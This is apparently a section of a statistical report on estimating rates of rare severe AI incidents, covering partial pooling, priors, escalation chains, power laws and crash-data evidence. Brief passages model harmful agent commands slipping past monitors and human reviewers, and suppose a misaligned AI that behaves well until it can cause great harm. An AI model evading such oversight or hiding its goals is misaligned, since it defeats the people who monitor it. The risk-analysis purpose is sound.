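If m is the average rate and v is the variance between the groups' true rates, then b = m/v, and the weight on a group's own record becomes

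w = v / (v + m/T)

The term m/T is the variance due to chance. The weight is therefore the share of the variation in observed rates that comes from real differences between groups. In the example it is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.25), or one third. In the next table, the average rate stays at 0.5 a year and the exposure at two years, and only the spread changes.

| Standard deviation between products | a | b (years) | Weight on own record | Estimate after no incidents | Estimate after five incidents |
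|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 20 | 40 | 5% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 83% | 0.08 | 2.17 |

As the spread goes to zero, b grows without limit and every product gets the average rate, which is full pooling. As the spread becomes very large, b approaches zero and each product keeps its own observed rate, so the estimate for a product without incidents returns to zero. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) derives a weight of the same form for normally distributed measurements.

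The spread also limits how much the other groups can contribute. The other 19 products in the example have 38 product-years of data, but the prior has only the weight of about four. More products would make the estimates of a and b more reliable, but they would not make b larger if products really differ this much. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit in medical research. If the standard deviation between studies is a quarter of that between individual patients, even an unlimited number of very large studies provides no more information about the next study's result than 16 of its own patients would.

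### Exchangeability

Partial pooling treats the groups' rates as draws from one distribution. This is reasonable if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change what the analyst expects before seeing the data. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* describes exchangeability as a judgement that the true values may differ but nobody can tell in advance which will be larger.

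Exchangeable groups need not be alike, though people often assume they must be. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes this point in response to the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who objected in 1972 to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differed widely. If schools differ this much, the estimated spread will be large and the model will pool them only weakly. If earlier records show which schools do better, the analyst can add those records to the model as a predictor.

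Bernardo gives the example of a drug trial in which patients differ in dose, sex and ethnic group. He would often treat patients who match on all three as exchangeable, but he would not treat all the patients that way. Similarly, even before looking at any incidents, an analyst has good reason to expect different injury rates from a robotaxi and a writing assistant. One solution is to pool robotaxis only with other robotaxis. Another, which statisticians call partial exchangeability, is to let the expected rate depend on the type of product and pool only the differences that remain.

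A reader commenting on the 2022 post pointed out that an exchangeable model ignores the order of the observations. The gamma-Poisson update similarly ignores when incidents happened, so a product with five incidents in two years gets an estimate of 1.17 a year whether all five happened in the first year, before a repair, or in the second. If the analyst suspects a trend, the model has to include one.

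### Why the same method fails for severity tiers

Pooling across the 20 products does not help much if none of them has had a severe incident. The average and variance of their observed rates are then both zero, so the calculation above gives no values for a and b. If the products share one rate, the rule of three puts it below 3/40, or 0.075 per product-year, but this is again only an upper bound. One could then add the tiers that do have incidents and treat each tier as another group.

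Even before seeing any data, everyone expects catastrophes to be rarer than minor incidents. A model that treats three severity tiers as exchangeable ignores this order and gives each a one-in-three prior chance of being the most frequent.

The invented data from the opening section show what follows. In five years, 190 incidents stayed minor, ten became moderate and none became severe, which gives observed rates of 38, 2 and 0 a year. Their average is 13.3 a year. The method used for the 20 products gives a ≈ 0.39 and b ≈ 0.029 years, and therefore a severe rate of

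0.39 / (0.029 + 5) ≈ 0.078 a year

or about one severe incident every 13 years. Because the three rates are so different, the estimated spread is very large and the average gets only 0.6% of the weight. But 0.6% of 13.3 is still enough to account for the whole estimate.

The result does not respond sensibly to the data, though it may look plausible. If the number of minor incidents doubled, the estimated severe rate would fall slightly, to 0.072 a year, because the larger gap between tiers would weaken the pooling. A catastrophic tier with no events in five years would get the same estimate as the severe tier, although catastrophes should be rarer. If the catastrophic tier were new and had no records, its estimate would start at the average rate, which is more than one catastrophe a month.

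Statisticians have known since around 1960 that pooling can reduce the total error even across unrelated quantities. A comment on the 2022 post quotes the statistician Herbert Robbins, whose examples were a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. The post explains that unrelated quantities will usually be far apart, so a hierarchical model will hardly pool them. The estimates for the common tiers here therefore barely move, but the severe tier has little protection, because an error that is tiny next to 38 incidents a year may be many times the severe tier's true rate. A model for tiers therefore needs to include their order and relate each tier's rate to the next.

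### Why a few groups barely determine the spread

Pooling within a tier depends on how much rates vary between groups, which is hard to estimate from only a few groups. Suppose an analyst knew each group's true rate, and the logarithms of the rates followed a normal distribution. With three groups, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the log rates would run from about half the observed value to six times that value. With eight groups, it would run from about two thirds to twice the observed value. Real data are less informative because the rates are uncertain.

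In this example, three products had zero, one and two incidents in two years. The table below compares four possible spreads, each with an average rate of 0.5 incidents a year. The relative likelihood is the probability of the three counts under each spread, divided by their probability with no spread.

| Standard deviation between products | Relative likelihood | Estimate for the product with no incidents |
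|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 1.12 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The data are only about five times as likely with no spread as with the largest spread, but the estimate for the product without incidents changes by a factor of six between the two. An analyst who picked the most likely spread would choose zero and give all three products the same rate with too much confidence. A fuller Bayesian analysis gives the spread its own prior and averages over its possible values.

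That prior affects the estimate. Suppose one analyst gives the four spreads prior probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from smallest to largest, and another uses the same percentages in reverse. For the product without incidents, the first estimates 0.40 incidents a year and the second 0.28.

### Choosing a prior for the spread

The standard reference on this choice is *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006). Gelman worked with normally distributed data but expected the reasoning to carry over to other hierarchical models. It applies most directly to incident rates if the analyst uses a normal distribution for the logarithms of the rates instead of a gamma distribution for the rates themselves.

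Some priors that look neutral strongly influence the estimate. Data can never rule out a spread of exactly zero between groups, because differences between observed values could always be due to chance. A prior that is flat on the logarithm of the spread puts unlimited weight on values near zero, so the posterior is not a valid probability distribution. A prior that is flat on the spread itself works with many groups, but with only one or two it in effect makes the spread infinite, and the model does no pooling.

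Gelman compared several priors on data from eight schools that had run coaching programmes for a university admissions test scored from 200 to 800. He compared the resulting estimates of how much the effect of coaching varied between schools. Under a flat prior, the data supported a standard deviation anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Analysts at the time often used an inverse-gamma prior for the variance because it made the computation easy. One version concentrated the standard deviation between 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior took the same shape. Another common version, which its users considered uninformative, pushed the estimate even closer to zero.

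When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the flat prior failed too, because it left a long tail of impossibly large values for the standard deviation between schools. He replaced it with a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, and set its scale to 25 points, a little more than the spread he expected. This removed most of the unrealistic values without much effect on the plausible ones. He advised starting with a flat prior on the standard deviation, and using a half-Cauchy or a related distribution when there are fewer than about five groups.

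Later advice has favoured priors that give less probability to large values. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), another post on Gelman's blog, reports a move from flat priors to the half-Cauchy and then to a half-normal with a scale of one. The half-normal has a similar shape near zero but a much shorter tail. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports simulations in which inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals than half-t priors, a family that includes the half-Cauchy. The shorter intervals contained the true value about as often, but the half-t priors usually estimated the standard deviation with less bias.

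Röver and colleagues studied the case of two to five groups and also mostly used half-normal priors. In their experience, the prior's exact shape matters less than the range of spreads where it puts most of its probability. They recommend choosing that range by working out what each spread would mean in practice. If the logarithms of the rates have a standard deviation of 0.5, 95% of groups have rates between 0.38 and 2.7 times the typical rate. The range is 0.14 to 7.1 times for a standard deviation of 1, and 0.02 to 50 times for a standard deviation of 2.

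Medical researchers usually use this standard deviation to describe how much a treatment's effect varies between trials, and they consider a value above 1 fairly extreme. Incident rates for AI products could easily vary more, because a chatbot for recipes and one for medical advice create very different opportunities for harm. A default prior from medicine might therefore pool the incident rates too strongly.

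Röver and colleagues also suggest that overestimating the spread is often less harmful than underestimating it, since a larger spread brings the analysis closer to separate estimates. But overestimating the spread can make the risk look too small for a product with no incidents. In the example with three products, that product's estimated rate falls from 0.50 a year with no spread to 0.08 a year with the largest spread. A safety analyst who wants to be cautious about products with no incidents should therefore also report the estimate under a small spread.

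## How can a model connect minor incidents to severe ones?

Severity tiers are not interchangeable groups, so a model needs an assumption about how the rate in one tier relates to the rate in the next. There are at least five ways to relate them, and not all of them raise the estimate for severe incidents when there are more minor ones.

In the invented record from the earlier sections, 190 incidents stayed minor over five years, ten became moderate and none became severe. If 380 had stayed minor and nothing else had changed, the estimated rate of severe incidents might be higher, lower or the same, depending on how the model links minor incidents to severe ones.

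### One total, divided by severity fractions

The simplest link has a single rate for all incidents and a fixed set of fractions that divides them among the tiers. If R is the overall rate, T the exposure and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the fractions that end up minor, moderate and severe, then

N ~ Poisson(R × T)

(N₁, N₂, N₃) ~ Multinomial(N; p₁, p₂, p₃)

severe rate = R × p₃

The multinomial distribution describes the counts when each incident falls independently into one of several tiers with fixed probabilities. The usual prior for the fractions is the Dirichlet distribution, which covers any set of positive fractions that add up to one. It has one parameter per tier, and these work like counts of earlier incidents. If they are α₁, α₂ and α₃, with sum α₀, and the overall rate has the gamma prior from the previous section, with shape a and rate b, then

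estimated severe rate = (a + N) / (b + T) × (α₃ + N₃) / (α₀ + N)

The table applies this formula to the invented record, with a and b close to zero.

| Prior for the fractions | Severe rate per year, 190 minor incidents | Severe rate per year, 380 minor incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier incident in each tier | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 earlier incidents, two of them severe | 0.067 | 0.112 |

With the weak prior, the additional minor incidents barely change the estimated rate of severe incidents, because they nearly double the overall rate but also nearly halve the severe fraction. The estimate of about 0.2 a year is the prior's one imaginary severe incident divided by five years. If a equals α₀, the two effects cancel exactly, and the model is equivalent to estimating each tier separately. An analyst could fit this model and wrongly believe that the minor incidents inform its estimate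 of the severe rate.

The strong prior changes this because it includes independent knowledge of the fractions, so each additional minor incident is mostly evidence that there are more incidents of every kind. A hierarchical model can help obtain that knowledge from records of similar systems. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, built such a model for blowouts on offshore oil rigs, using a multinomial distribution to connect near-accidents to accidents.

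In *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, ExxonMobil researchers Tewari and Paiva (2022) divide workplace incidents into six levels, from no injury to several deaths. In their model, the incident rate for each hazard depends partly on how often observers see people working unsafely, so the estimate can change before anyone is hurt. For AI, the share of audited outputs that break a safety rule might be used in the same way.

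Tewari and Paiva also use the worst injury that each incident could plausibly have caused. This is appealing when actual severe incidents are rare, but the results then depend heavily on reviewers' judgments. In the invented record with the weak prior, suppose reviewers decide that one of the 190 minor incidents could have been severe. Under the published updating rule, the estimated severe fraction rises from 0.49% to 0.98%, about as much as if a severe incident had happened. Because the worst plausible outcome is worse than the typical one, using this rule routinely could make severe incidents look much too common.

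The link also assumes that the fractions stay constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, gives a reason to doubt this. AI incidents per unit of use appear to be falling, while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. A prominent case in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2026 the number of lawsuits over deaths was growing. If both trends are real, a model with fixed fractions would estimate that severe incidents are becoming rarer because minor ones are.

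### A chain of escalation probabilities

Another approach follows each incident upwards through the tiers. Let r₁ be the rate of incidents that are at least minor, r₂ the rate of those that are at least moderate, and r₃ the rate of severe ones. With escalation probabilities q₁ and q₂,

r₂ = r₁ × q₁

r₃ = r₂ × q₂ = r₁ × q₁ × q₂

A model can link minor incidents to severe ones by assuming that every severe incident was first a lesser one. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* (1990) introduced this assumption as "random escalation" to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting. Its model took priors from engineers' judgments and updated them with the record of lesser incidents.

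The probability of the invented record is a product of three terms: a Poisson probability for the 200 incidents, a binomial probability that ten of the 200 became moderate, and a binomial probability that none of those ten became severe. Each unknown appears in only one term, so if the priors are also independent, the analyst can update each unknown from its own counts. *Forecasting severe nuclear accidents*, related work from the University of California, Berkeley, proves a general version of this result. It also proves that the model keeps its structure when the analyst merges or splits tiers. Without the moderate tier, for example, the chance of going from minor to severe is q₁ × q₂, which is again an escalation probability.

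The model with severity fractions is a special case of the chain. A Dirichlet prior on the fractions is equivalent to independent beta priors on the two steps, Beta(α₂ + α₃, α₁) for q₁ and Beta(α₃, α₂) for q₂. The general chain lets the analyst choose each step's prior freely, which is useful when the early steps have plenty of data and the last one has none.

With independent priors, 190 additional minor incidents again barely change the estimated rate of severe incidents. They leave q₂ unchanged. They raise r₁ and lower q₁, but the product r₁q₁ stays near two moderate incidents a year because the record already shows that rate directly.

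Partial pooling of the escalation probabilities gives a different result. Suppose the analyst centres the prior for q₂ on the observed value of q₁ and gives it the weight of 40 incidents. In the original record q₁ is one in 20, so the prior is Beta(2, 38). After ten moderate incidents with no escalation, the estimate of q₂ is 2/50, or 4%, which gives a severe rate of 0.08 a year. With 380 minor incidents, q₁ falls to one in 39, and the same calculation gives a severe rate of 0.041 a year. The additional minor incidents roughly halve the estimate because, under partial pooling, they count as evidence that incidents in general seldom escalate.

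Lowering the estimate makes sense if there are more minor incidents because systems have become better at containing small failures, since they may also be better at containing large ones. But the lower estimate is falsely reassuring if only the reporting has changed.

### How uncertainty builds up along a chain

Taking logarithms turns the chain into a sum:

log r₃ = log r₁ + log q₁ + log q₂

When the terms are independent, their variances add:

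Var(log r₃) = Var(log r₁) + Var(log q₁) + Var(log q₂)

Each step therefore makes the severe rate more uncertain, however good the data on minor incidents. Suppose the analyst knows r₁ exactly and each escalation probability to within a factor of three either way with 95% confidence, and that the logarithm of each probability has a normal distribution. The uncertainty in the final rate then depends on the number of steps and on whether the errors are independent.

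| Steps | Factor either way, independent errors | Factor either way, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 |

If the estimate for each of n steps is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3 to the power of √n. Identical errors would not cancel, and they could arise if one group of experts judged all the steps and was consistently too optimistic. Splitting a hard question into many easier ones therefore makes the answer look too precise if the analyst wrongly treats the errors as independent.

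At the other extreme, an analyst may know nothing about any step and treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models (v2.8)* (2016) notes that the logarithm of a product of n such probabilities has a mean of −n and a variance of n. For three steps, the central 90% range for the probability of the whole chain runs from about 0.2% to 44%.

A sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal one. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) tested this approximation on only two uncertain risk factors and found it close to a simulation of their product. The lognormal's long upper tail pulls its mean above its median. In the four-step example with independent errors, the mean severe rate is about 1.9 times the median,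 so an analyst who multiplies the medians of the steps will report too low an expected rate.

### Event trees and the level of automation

Engineers often draw an escalation chain as an event tree. The tree starts with a failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. For example, an AI agent might issue a harmful command, an automated monitor might miss it, and a human reviewer might then approve it. The escalation probabilities are the chance that the monitor misses the command and the chance that the reviewer then approves it.

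Each probability has to apply to the incidents that reach that step. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 harmful commands a year, and the monitor and the reviewer each miss 5% of harmful commands in ordinary tests. If their misses are independent, 2.5 harmful commands a year get past both. But the commands that get past the monitor may be the ones that look most innocent. If the reviewer misses 40% of those, the number is 20 a year. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) deals with a similar problem. A safety system's probability of failing in an accident generally differs from its probability of failing in normal conditions, but the two probabilities are related. A copula, which joins separate distributions into one joint distribution, lets evidence about normal conditions shift the estimate for an accident without assuming the two probabilities are equal.

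AI researchers have started to use models of this type. The last step in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines estimates for the parts of a scenario into a yearly probability of at least one successful incident and an expected amount of harm. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can therefore represent dependence between safeguards, if someone can estimate that dependence.

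Escalation probabilities may also change as people give AI systems more authority. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure, H is harm, S is the size of the loss, and A is the level of automation from 0 to 1. The middle term is an escalation probability, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. The formula assumes that harm requires a failure and that automation does not affect how often failures happen. If a failed output always causes harm once the system acts on it, the middle term is the probability that nobody stops the output in time. A company could estimate this from how quickly people detect errors and how often they manage to override the system.

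In an invented example, Srivastava and Sah consider a lender whose AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them. They assume that 15% of the failures cause harm when humans review larger loans, which gives 4.5 harmful incidents a month. With almost full automation they assume 85%, which gives 25.5. Nobody has measured these percentages, but if they were right, an analyst who estimated the escalation probability under human review and kept using it after the lender automated its approvals would underestimate the number of harmful incidents by a factor of 5.7.

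A record of near misses is also of little use for estimating harm unless it shows whether the system operated with human review. One more failure adds 0.15 expected harmful incidents with human review and 0.85 without it. Srivastava and Sah note that most classifications of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database, have no field for the level of automation.

Their formula doesn't give the rate of severe incidents, because it includes only the average loss. An average of $50,000 could mean that every harmful incident costs $50,000, or that one in 1,000 costs $50 million and the rest cost nothing. A model with severity tiers needs another escalation probability, from harm to severe harm, which may also increase with automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that an AI agent can take several harmful actions before anyone notices, which would make the harm larger as well as more likely.

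The framework's main case study also shows how hard it is to learn these quantities from one disaster. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah divide that loss by 0.9 and by an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. This calculation treats $440 million as the expected loss, but it is the loss from a failure that had already happened. An expected loss would also average over the deployments that went well, and a single loss is consistent with almost any probability of failure.

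### A straight line in the logarithm of the rate

A chain needs a separate probability for each step. If rates fall steadily as severity rises, two numbers can describe all the tiers. Give tier k a severity score s(k), and let r(k) be the rate of incidents at least that severe. Then

log₁₀ r(k) = c − b × s(k) + e(k)

Here c sets the height of the line and b sets its slope. The random departure e(k) has a mean of zero and lets a tier lie somewhat above or below the line. Without departures, raising the score by one divides the rate by 10^b, so the line is equivalent to an escalation chain in which every step between evenly spaced tiers has the same probability.

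If the score is the logarithm of the harm x, so that one more point means ten times as much harm, the line becomes

log₁₀ r = c − b × log₁₀ x

r = 10^c × x^(−b)

This is a power law, the same form that seismologists use for earthquakes and call the Gutenberg–Richter law. The choice of severity scale is as much an assumption about the world as the straight line is, because if the score is the amount of harm itself, the rate instead falls exponentially with harm and extreme events are far less likely.

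If the three tiers in the invented record have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the line predicts 0.1 severe incidents a year, the same as the fixed ratio in the opening section. But if a moderate incident does ten times as much harm as a minor one, and a severe incident 100 times as much as a moderate one, the severe tier has a score of 3 and the predicted rate falls to 0.005 a year, a twentieth of the first estimate. The steps of the MIT AI Incident Tracker are also uneven, so the choice of scores would matter there too. Tewari and Paiva assign each injury level a loss that rises tenfold at every step from the first level, but they describe the values as rather arbitrary.

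More minor incidents make the line steeper, which lowers the severe estimate. With 380 minor incidents, the rate of incidents that are at least minor is 78 a year and the moderate rate is still 2, so the predicted severe rate falls from 0.1 to 0.051 a year. But if the analyst already knows the slope from other data, more minor incidents raise the whole line, including the severe estimate.

An error in the slope also matters more the further the line extends beyond the data. If b is wrong by 0.1, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of 1.6 after two tenfold increases in harm and by a factor of 4 after six. The error grows as it would in a chain with the same error at every step, because the same slope applies throughout.

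#### Cyber catastrophes

Insurers have recently applied a power law to cyber incidents. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with several victims. Four of these were catastrophes that cost the economy about $1 billion or more. Because the claims did not show total economic losses, they measured the size of each event by its number of victims. The fitted slope was 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare.

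The line implies that the largest events dominate the expected harm. Events ten times larger are only 5.5 times rarer, so they contribute about 1.8 times as much to total harm. With a slope below 1, the average loss is infinite unless something limits how large an event can be.

The largest event in Henderson and colleagues' data is the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer software MOVEit. They estimate that an event 100 times as large would happen about once every 206 years. This is an average over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times makes the event look rarer than averaging yearly rates does. If half the samples implied one event every 10 years and half implied one every 400 years, the average wait would be 205 years, but the average rate would be one event about every 20 years.

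Historical losses give the model mixed support. It predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, the historical catalogue contains nine events of that larger size, $10 billion, in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues note that most of the historical losses came before 2005, and that with a slightly higher threshold there has been only one such event since then. Two thinner-tailed distributions fitted the data slightly, but not significantly, better than the power law. It is therefore unclear from the data how quickly the rate falls beyond the largest events on record.

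#### Errors by language models

One study, *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), has tested a line of this kind on AI data. Wang asked each of 21 open-weight language models 10,000 factual questions and had other language models rate the severity of every error from 0 to 4. Wang then fitted the line to errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The predicted ranking of the models correlated only weakly with the actual ranking (rank correlation 0.44). The predictions were far too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none.

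The slopes for easy and hard questions were similar on average, but the whole line was higher for hard questions, so a model fitted only to easy ones placed it too low. An analyst who extrapolates from minor AI incidents risks the same error if severe ones tend to arise in harder or less familiar uses.

The slope also depended on which errors Wang included, and none of the 21 models followed a pure power law. When the fit used all errors, larger models had steeper lines, which suggests that their severe errors were relatively rare. When it used only the more severe errors, larger models tended to have flatter lines, which suggests that their severe errors were relatively common. A forecast based mainly on minor errors could therefore have ranked the models in the wrong order.

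### Correlated effects across tiers

The links so far describe how tiers relate within one record. With records from many groups, such as AI products, an analyst can ask whether those with unusually many minor incidents also have unusually many severe ones. The multivariate Poisson-lognormal model does this by giving each group i a separate random effect u in every tier k:

N(i, k) ~ Poisson(T(i) × r(i, k))

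log r(i, k) = m(k) + u(i, k)

T(i) is the exposure of group i, and m(k) is the typical log rate for tier k. Each group's effects follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviation σ(k) for tier k, and correlation ρ between each pair of tiers.

Ma, Kockelman and Damien (2008), in *A Multivariate Poisson-Lognormal Regression Model for Prediction of Crash Counts by Severity*, used this model for crashes on rural roads. It replaced an older model that added the same random number of crashes to every severity tier of a road segment, although fatal crashes are much rarer than minor ones. The older model also could not represent negative correlations between tiers. With correlated effects, each pair of tiers can have its own correlation.

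The correlation determines how much a group's minor incidents can reveal about its severe ones. The severe effect splits into a part that follows from the minor effect and an independent remainder v:

u(severe) = ρ × (σ(severe) / σ(minor)) × u(minor) + v

The first part has variance ρ² × σ(severe)², so the remainder must have the rest:

Var(v) = (1 − ρ²) × σ(severe)²

Knowing the minor effect exactly therefore removes a fraction ρ² of the severe effect's variance. The next table uses an assumed standard deviation of 1 for the severe effect on the natural log scale.

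| Correlation | Variance removed | Remaining 95% range for a group's severe rate, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 2.3 |

A correlation of 0.5 barely narrows the range of plausible values for the severe effect. The gain is even smaller in practice because nobody knows the minor effect exactly. If the data reduce the variance of the minor effect by a proportion w, the variance of the severe effect falls by a proportion ρ² × w, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects. With a correlation of 0.9 and w = 0.5, the reduction is about 40%.

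If the correlation is positive, an additional minor incident raises the estimate of that product's severe rate. When the effects in both tiers have equal standard deviations, a product known to have twice the typical minor rate has an expected severe effect equivalent to 1.9 times the typical severe rate if ρ = 0.9, and 1.4 times if ρ = 0.5. If the correlation is negative, more minor incidents lower the estimate. The correlation could be negative if companies that report small failures diligently also fix them before they grow.

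But the typical severe rate, m(severe), does not depend on the minor incidents. If no product has ever had a severe incident, the model may help show which products are riskier than others, but the overall level still comes from the prior. The correlation would also have to come from a prior or from other fields, because an empty tier contains almost no information about it. Even a few severe events can help, however. In *Multivariate hierarchical analysis of car crashes data considering a spatial network lattice*, Gilardi, Mateu and colleagues (2020) could not properly estimate how severe crashes varied between roads in Leeds until they let the effects for slight and severe crashes correlate.

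When severe events are rare, the correlation between the counts is a poor guide to ρ, and a low value doesn't show that minor incidents are irrelevant. Suppose products average ten minor incidents and 0.01 severe ones, both effects have a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is 0.9. The counts then have a correlation of only about 0.11, because chance largely determines which products have a severe incident.

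### Severe events that have no minor version

Some severe events may not begin as minor incidents at all. An analyst can allow for this by adding a separate rate h to the escalation chain:

r₃ = r₁ × q₁ × q₂ + h

Minor incidents affect only the first term. Suppose escalation contributes 0.01 severe incidents a year, and the prior for h is a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and a rate of 20 years, which has a mean of 0.05 a year. If the escalation term is known, five years without a severe incident lower the estimate for h to 1/25, or 0.04 a year. Adding escalation gives a total of 0.05 severe incidents a year. Preventing half of all minor incidents, with the escalation probabilities unchanged, would lower that total by only 10%, to 0.045. If an analyst left out h, the same prevention would appear to halve the risk.

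The separate term might represent a loss of control over an advanced AI system whose goals differ from those of its operators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists this as one reason why rare, very large events could come to dominate losses from AI agents. A system that behaved well until it had the means to cause great harm might leave few minor incidents behind. By contrast, Henderson and colleagues assume that small and catastrophic cyber events come from the same distribution. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), both the scenario structure and the parameter values are disputed for catastrophic AI risks, so there is no agreed reason to set h to zero or to give it any particular size.

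The closest thing to evidence from AI systems comes from Wang, who had three experts sort a sample of 519 errors by type. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications, in which the model confidently presents invented information. Among the more severe errors, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications. If severe errors have different causes, counting mild errors such as wrong dates will not show how often a model makes severe ones such as inventing a court ruling. But the difference between the groups is partly due to the rating scale, because its top levels are defined as fabrication. The result also concerns answers to factual questions, and it doesn't show that severe AI incidents in the world have different causes from minor ones.

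A severe event would provide some evidence about h, but counting it would not show whether it came from escalation or the separate source. If the rate is 0.01 for escalation and 0.04 for the separate source, the chance that the event came from escalation is 20%. Investigators could refine that estimate by checking whether the event passed through a stage at which it would have counted as a minor incident. Incident records would therefore need to include each event's history as well as its final severity.

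## Has pooling across severity levels worked in other fields?

Road-safety researchers have fitted joint models of severity to large sets of crash records, and their estimates for fatal and serious crashes became much more precise. There is less evidence that they also became more accurate. Data from American mines suggest that most minor injuries add little to a forecast of deaths that already accounts for hours worked.

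### Crashes on rural roads in Pennsylvania

*Bayesian Multivariate Poisson Log-Normal Models for Crash Severity Modeling and Site Ranking* (Aguero-Valverde and Jovanis, 2009) reports the clearest gains in precision. It applies the model of correlated effects from the previous section to rural roads in central Pennsylvania, and compares that model with separate models for each severity level. The joint model fitted the data better and cut the standard deviation of the estimated crash frequencies by 20% overall, 40% for fatal crashes and 48% for crashes with major injuries.

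In simple cases, a standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. By that rule, a 40% cut has the same effect as collecting 2.8 times the data, and a 48% cut the same effect as collecting 3.7 times. This is a large gain for a road agency, which would otherwise need years to collect more data on fatal crashes.

The correlations between severity levels ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 and were highest between adjacent levels. Squaring them gives the share of variance in one level's effect that another could account for, which ranged from 22% to 94%. Jovanis, Aguero and Wu (2008) described the same research to the state's transport department in *Statewide Crash Analysis and Forecasting*, using five levels from deaths to property damage only. They reported that fatal and serious-injury crashes correlated strongly with each other but only slightly with the milder levels. Serious-injury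 crashes therefore probably improved the estimates for fatal crashes more than the far more common minor crashes did.

The joint model also changed which roads looked most dangerous. Aguero-Valverde and Jovanis ranked segments by the expected cost of their crashes, and the top segments had higher costs under the joint model because it predicted more deaths and major injuries there. Comparing both rankings with later crashes would show which was better.

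### Precision and accuracy

A posterior standard deviation measures how uncertain an estimate is if the model's assumptions are right. If they are wrong, a joint model can give a precise but inaccurate estimate. Suppose the effects for minor and severe crashes both have a standard deviation of 1, and a segment's minor effect is known to be one standard deviation above average. The model estimates the correlation between the two effects as 0.9, but the true value is 0.3.

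| | Model's belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected severe effect | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Remaining standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The model's 95% interval for the severe effect runs from 0.05 to 1.75. It is less than half as wide as it should be, and it would contain the true effect only 54% of the time.

Aguero-Valverde and Jovanis tested fit and precision, and recommended further tests of such models. Gilardi and colleagues, who studied crashes in Leeds, used two scores that reward a close fit and penalise complexity to compare their models. Such scores give some idea of how well a model would predict new data of the same kind, but they don't test its forecasts for a later year. Only Ma and colleagues compared predicted crash counts with observed ones.

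### Predictions for Washington State highways

Ma and colleagues fitted their model to crashes in 2002 on 7,773 segments of rural two-lane highway in the Puget Sound region, averaging about 100 metres each. These segments had 532 crashes with property damage only, 405 with possible, non-disabling or disabling injuries, and 16 with deaths. Ma and colleagues then predicted crash totals for 13,050 segments and compared the joint model with two kinds of separate model.

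| Crash severity | Observed | Joint model | Separate Poisson models | Separate negative binomial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 981 | 1,013 | 1,050 | 1,039 |
| Possible injury | 331 | 358 | 433 | 397 |
| Non-disabling injury | 287 | 310 | 384 | 345 |
| Disabling injury | 83 | 97 | 121 | 105 |
| Fatal | 23 | 27 | 30 | 30 |

All the models predicted too many crashes, but the joint model came closest at every severity level. This is encouraging, but the test seems to include the segments used to fit the model, even though Ma and colleagues call the predictions out-of-sample. They fitted the model to a random 60% of the region's segments, and those 7,773 segments are about 60% of the 13,050 in the test. If the test did include them, only seven of the 23 fatal crashes were outside the fitting data, which made the test easier.

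The evidence on fatal crashes is also weak because there were so few. If the number of fatal crashes follows a Poisson distribution, a count of 23 is only about twice as likely when the expected number is 27 as when it is 30. The totals don't show whether the model identified the right segments, which is what a highway agency most needs to know.

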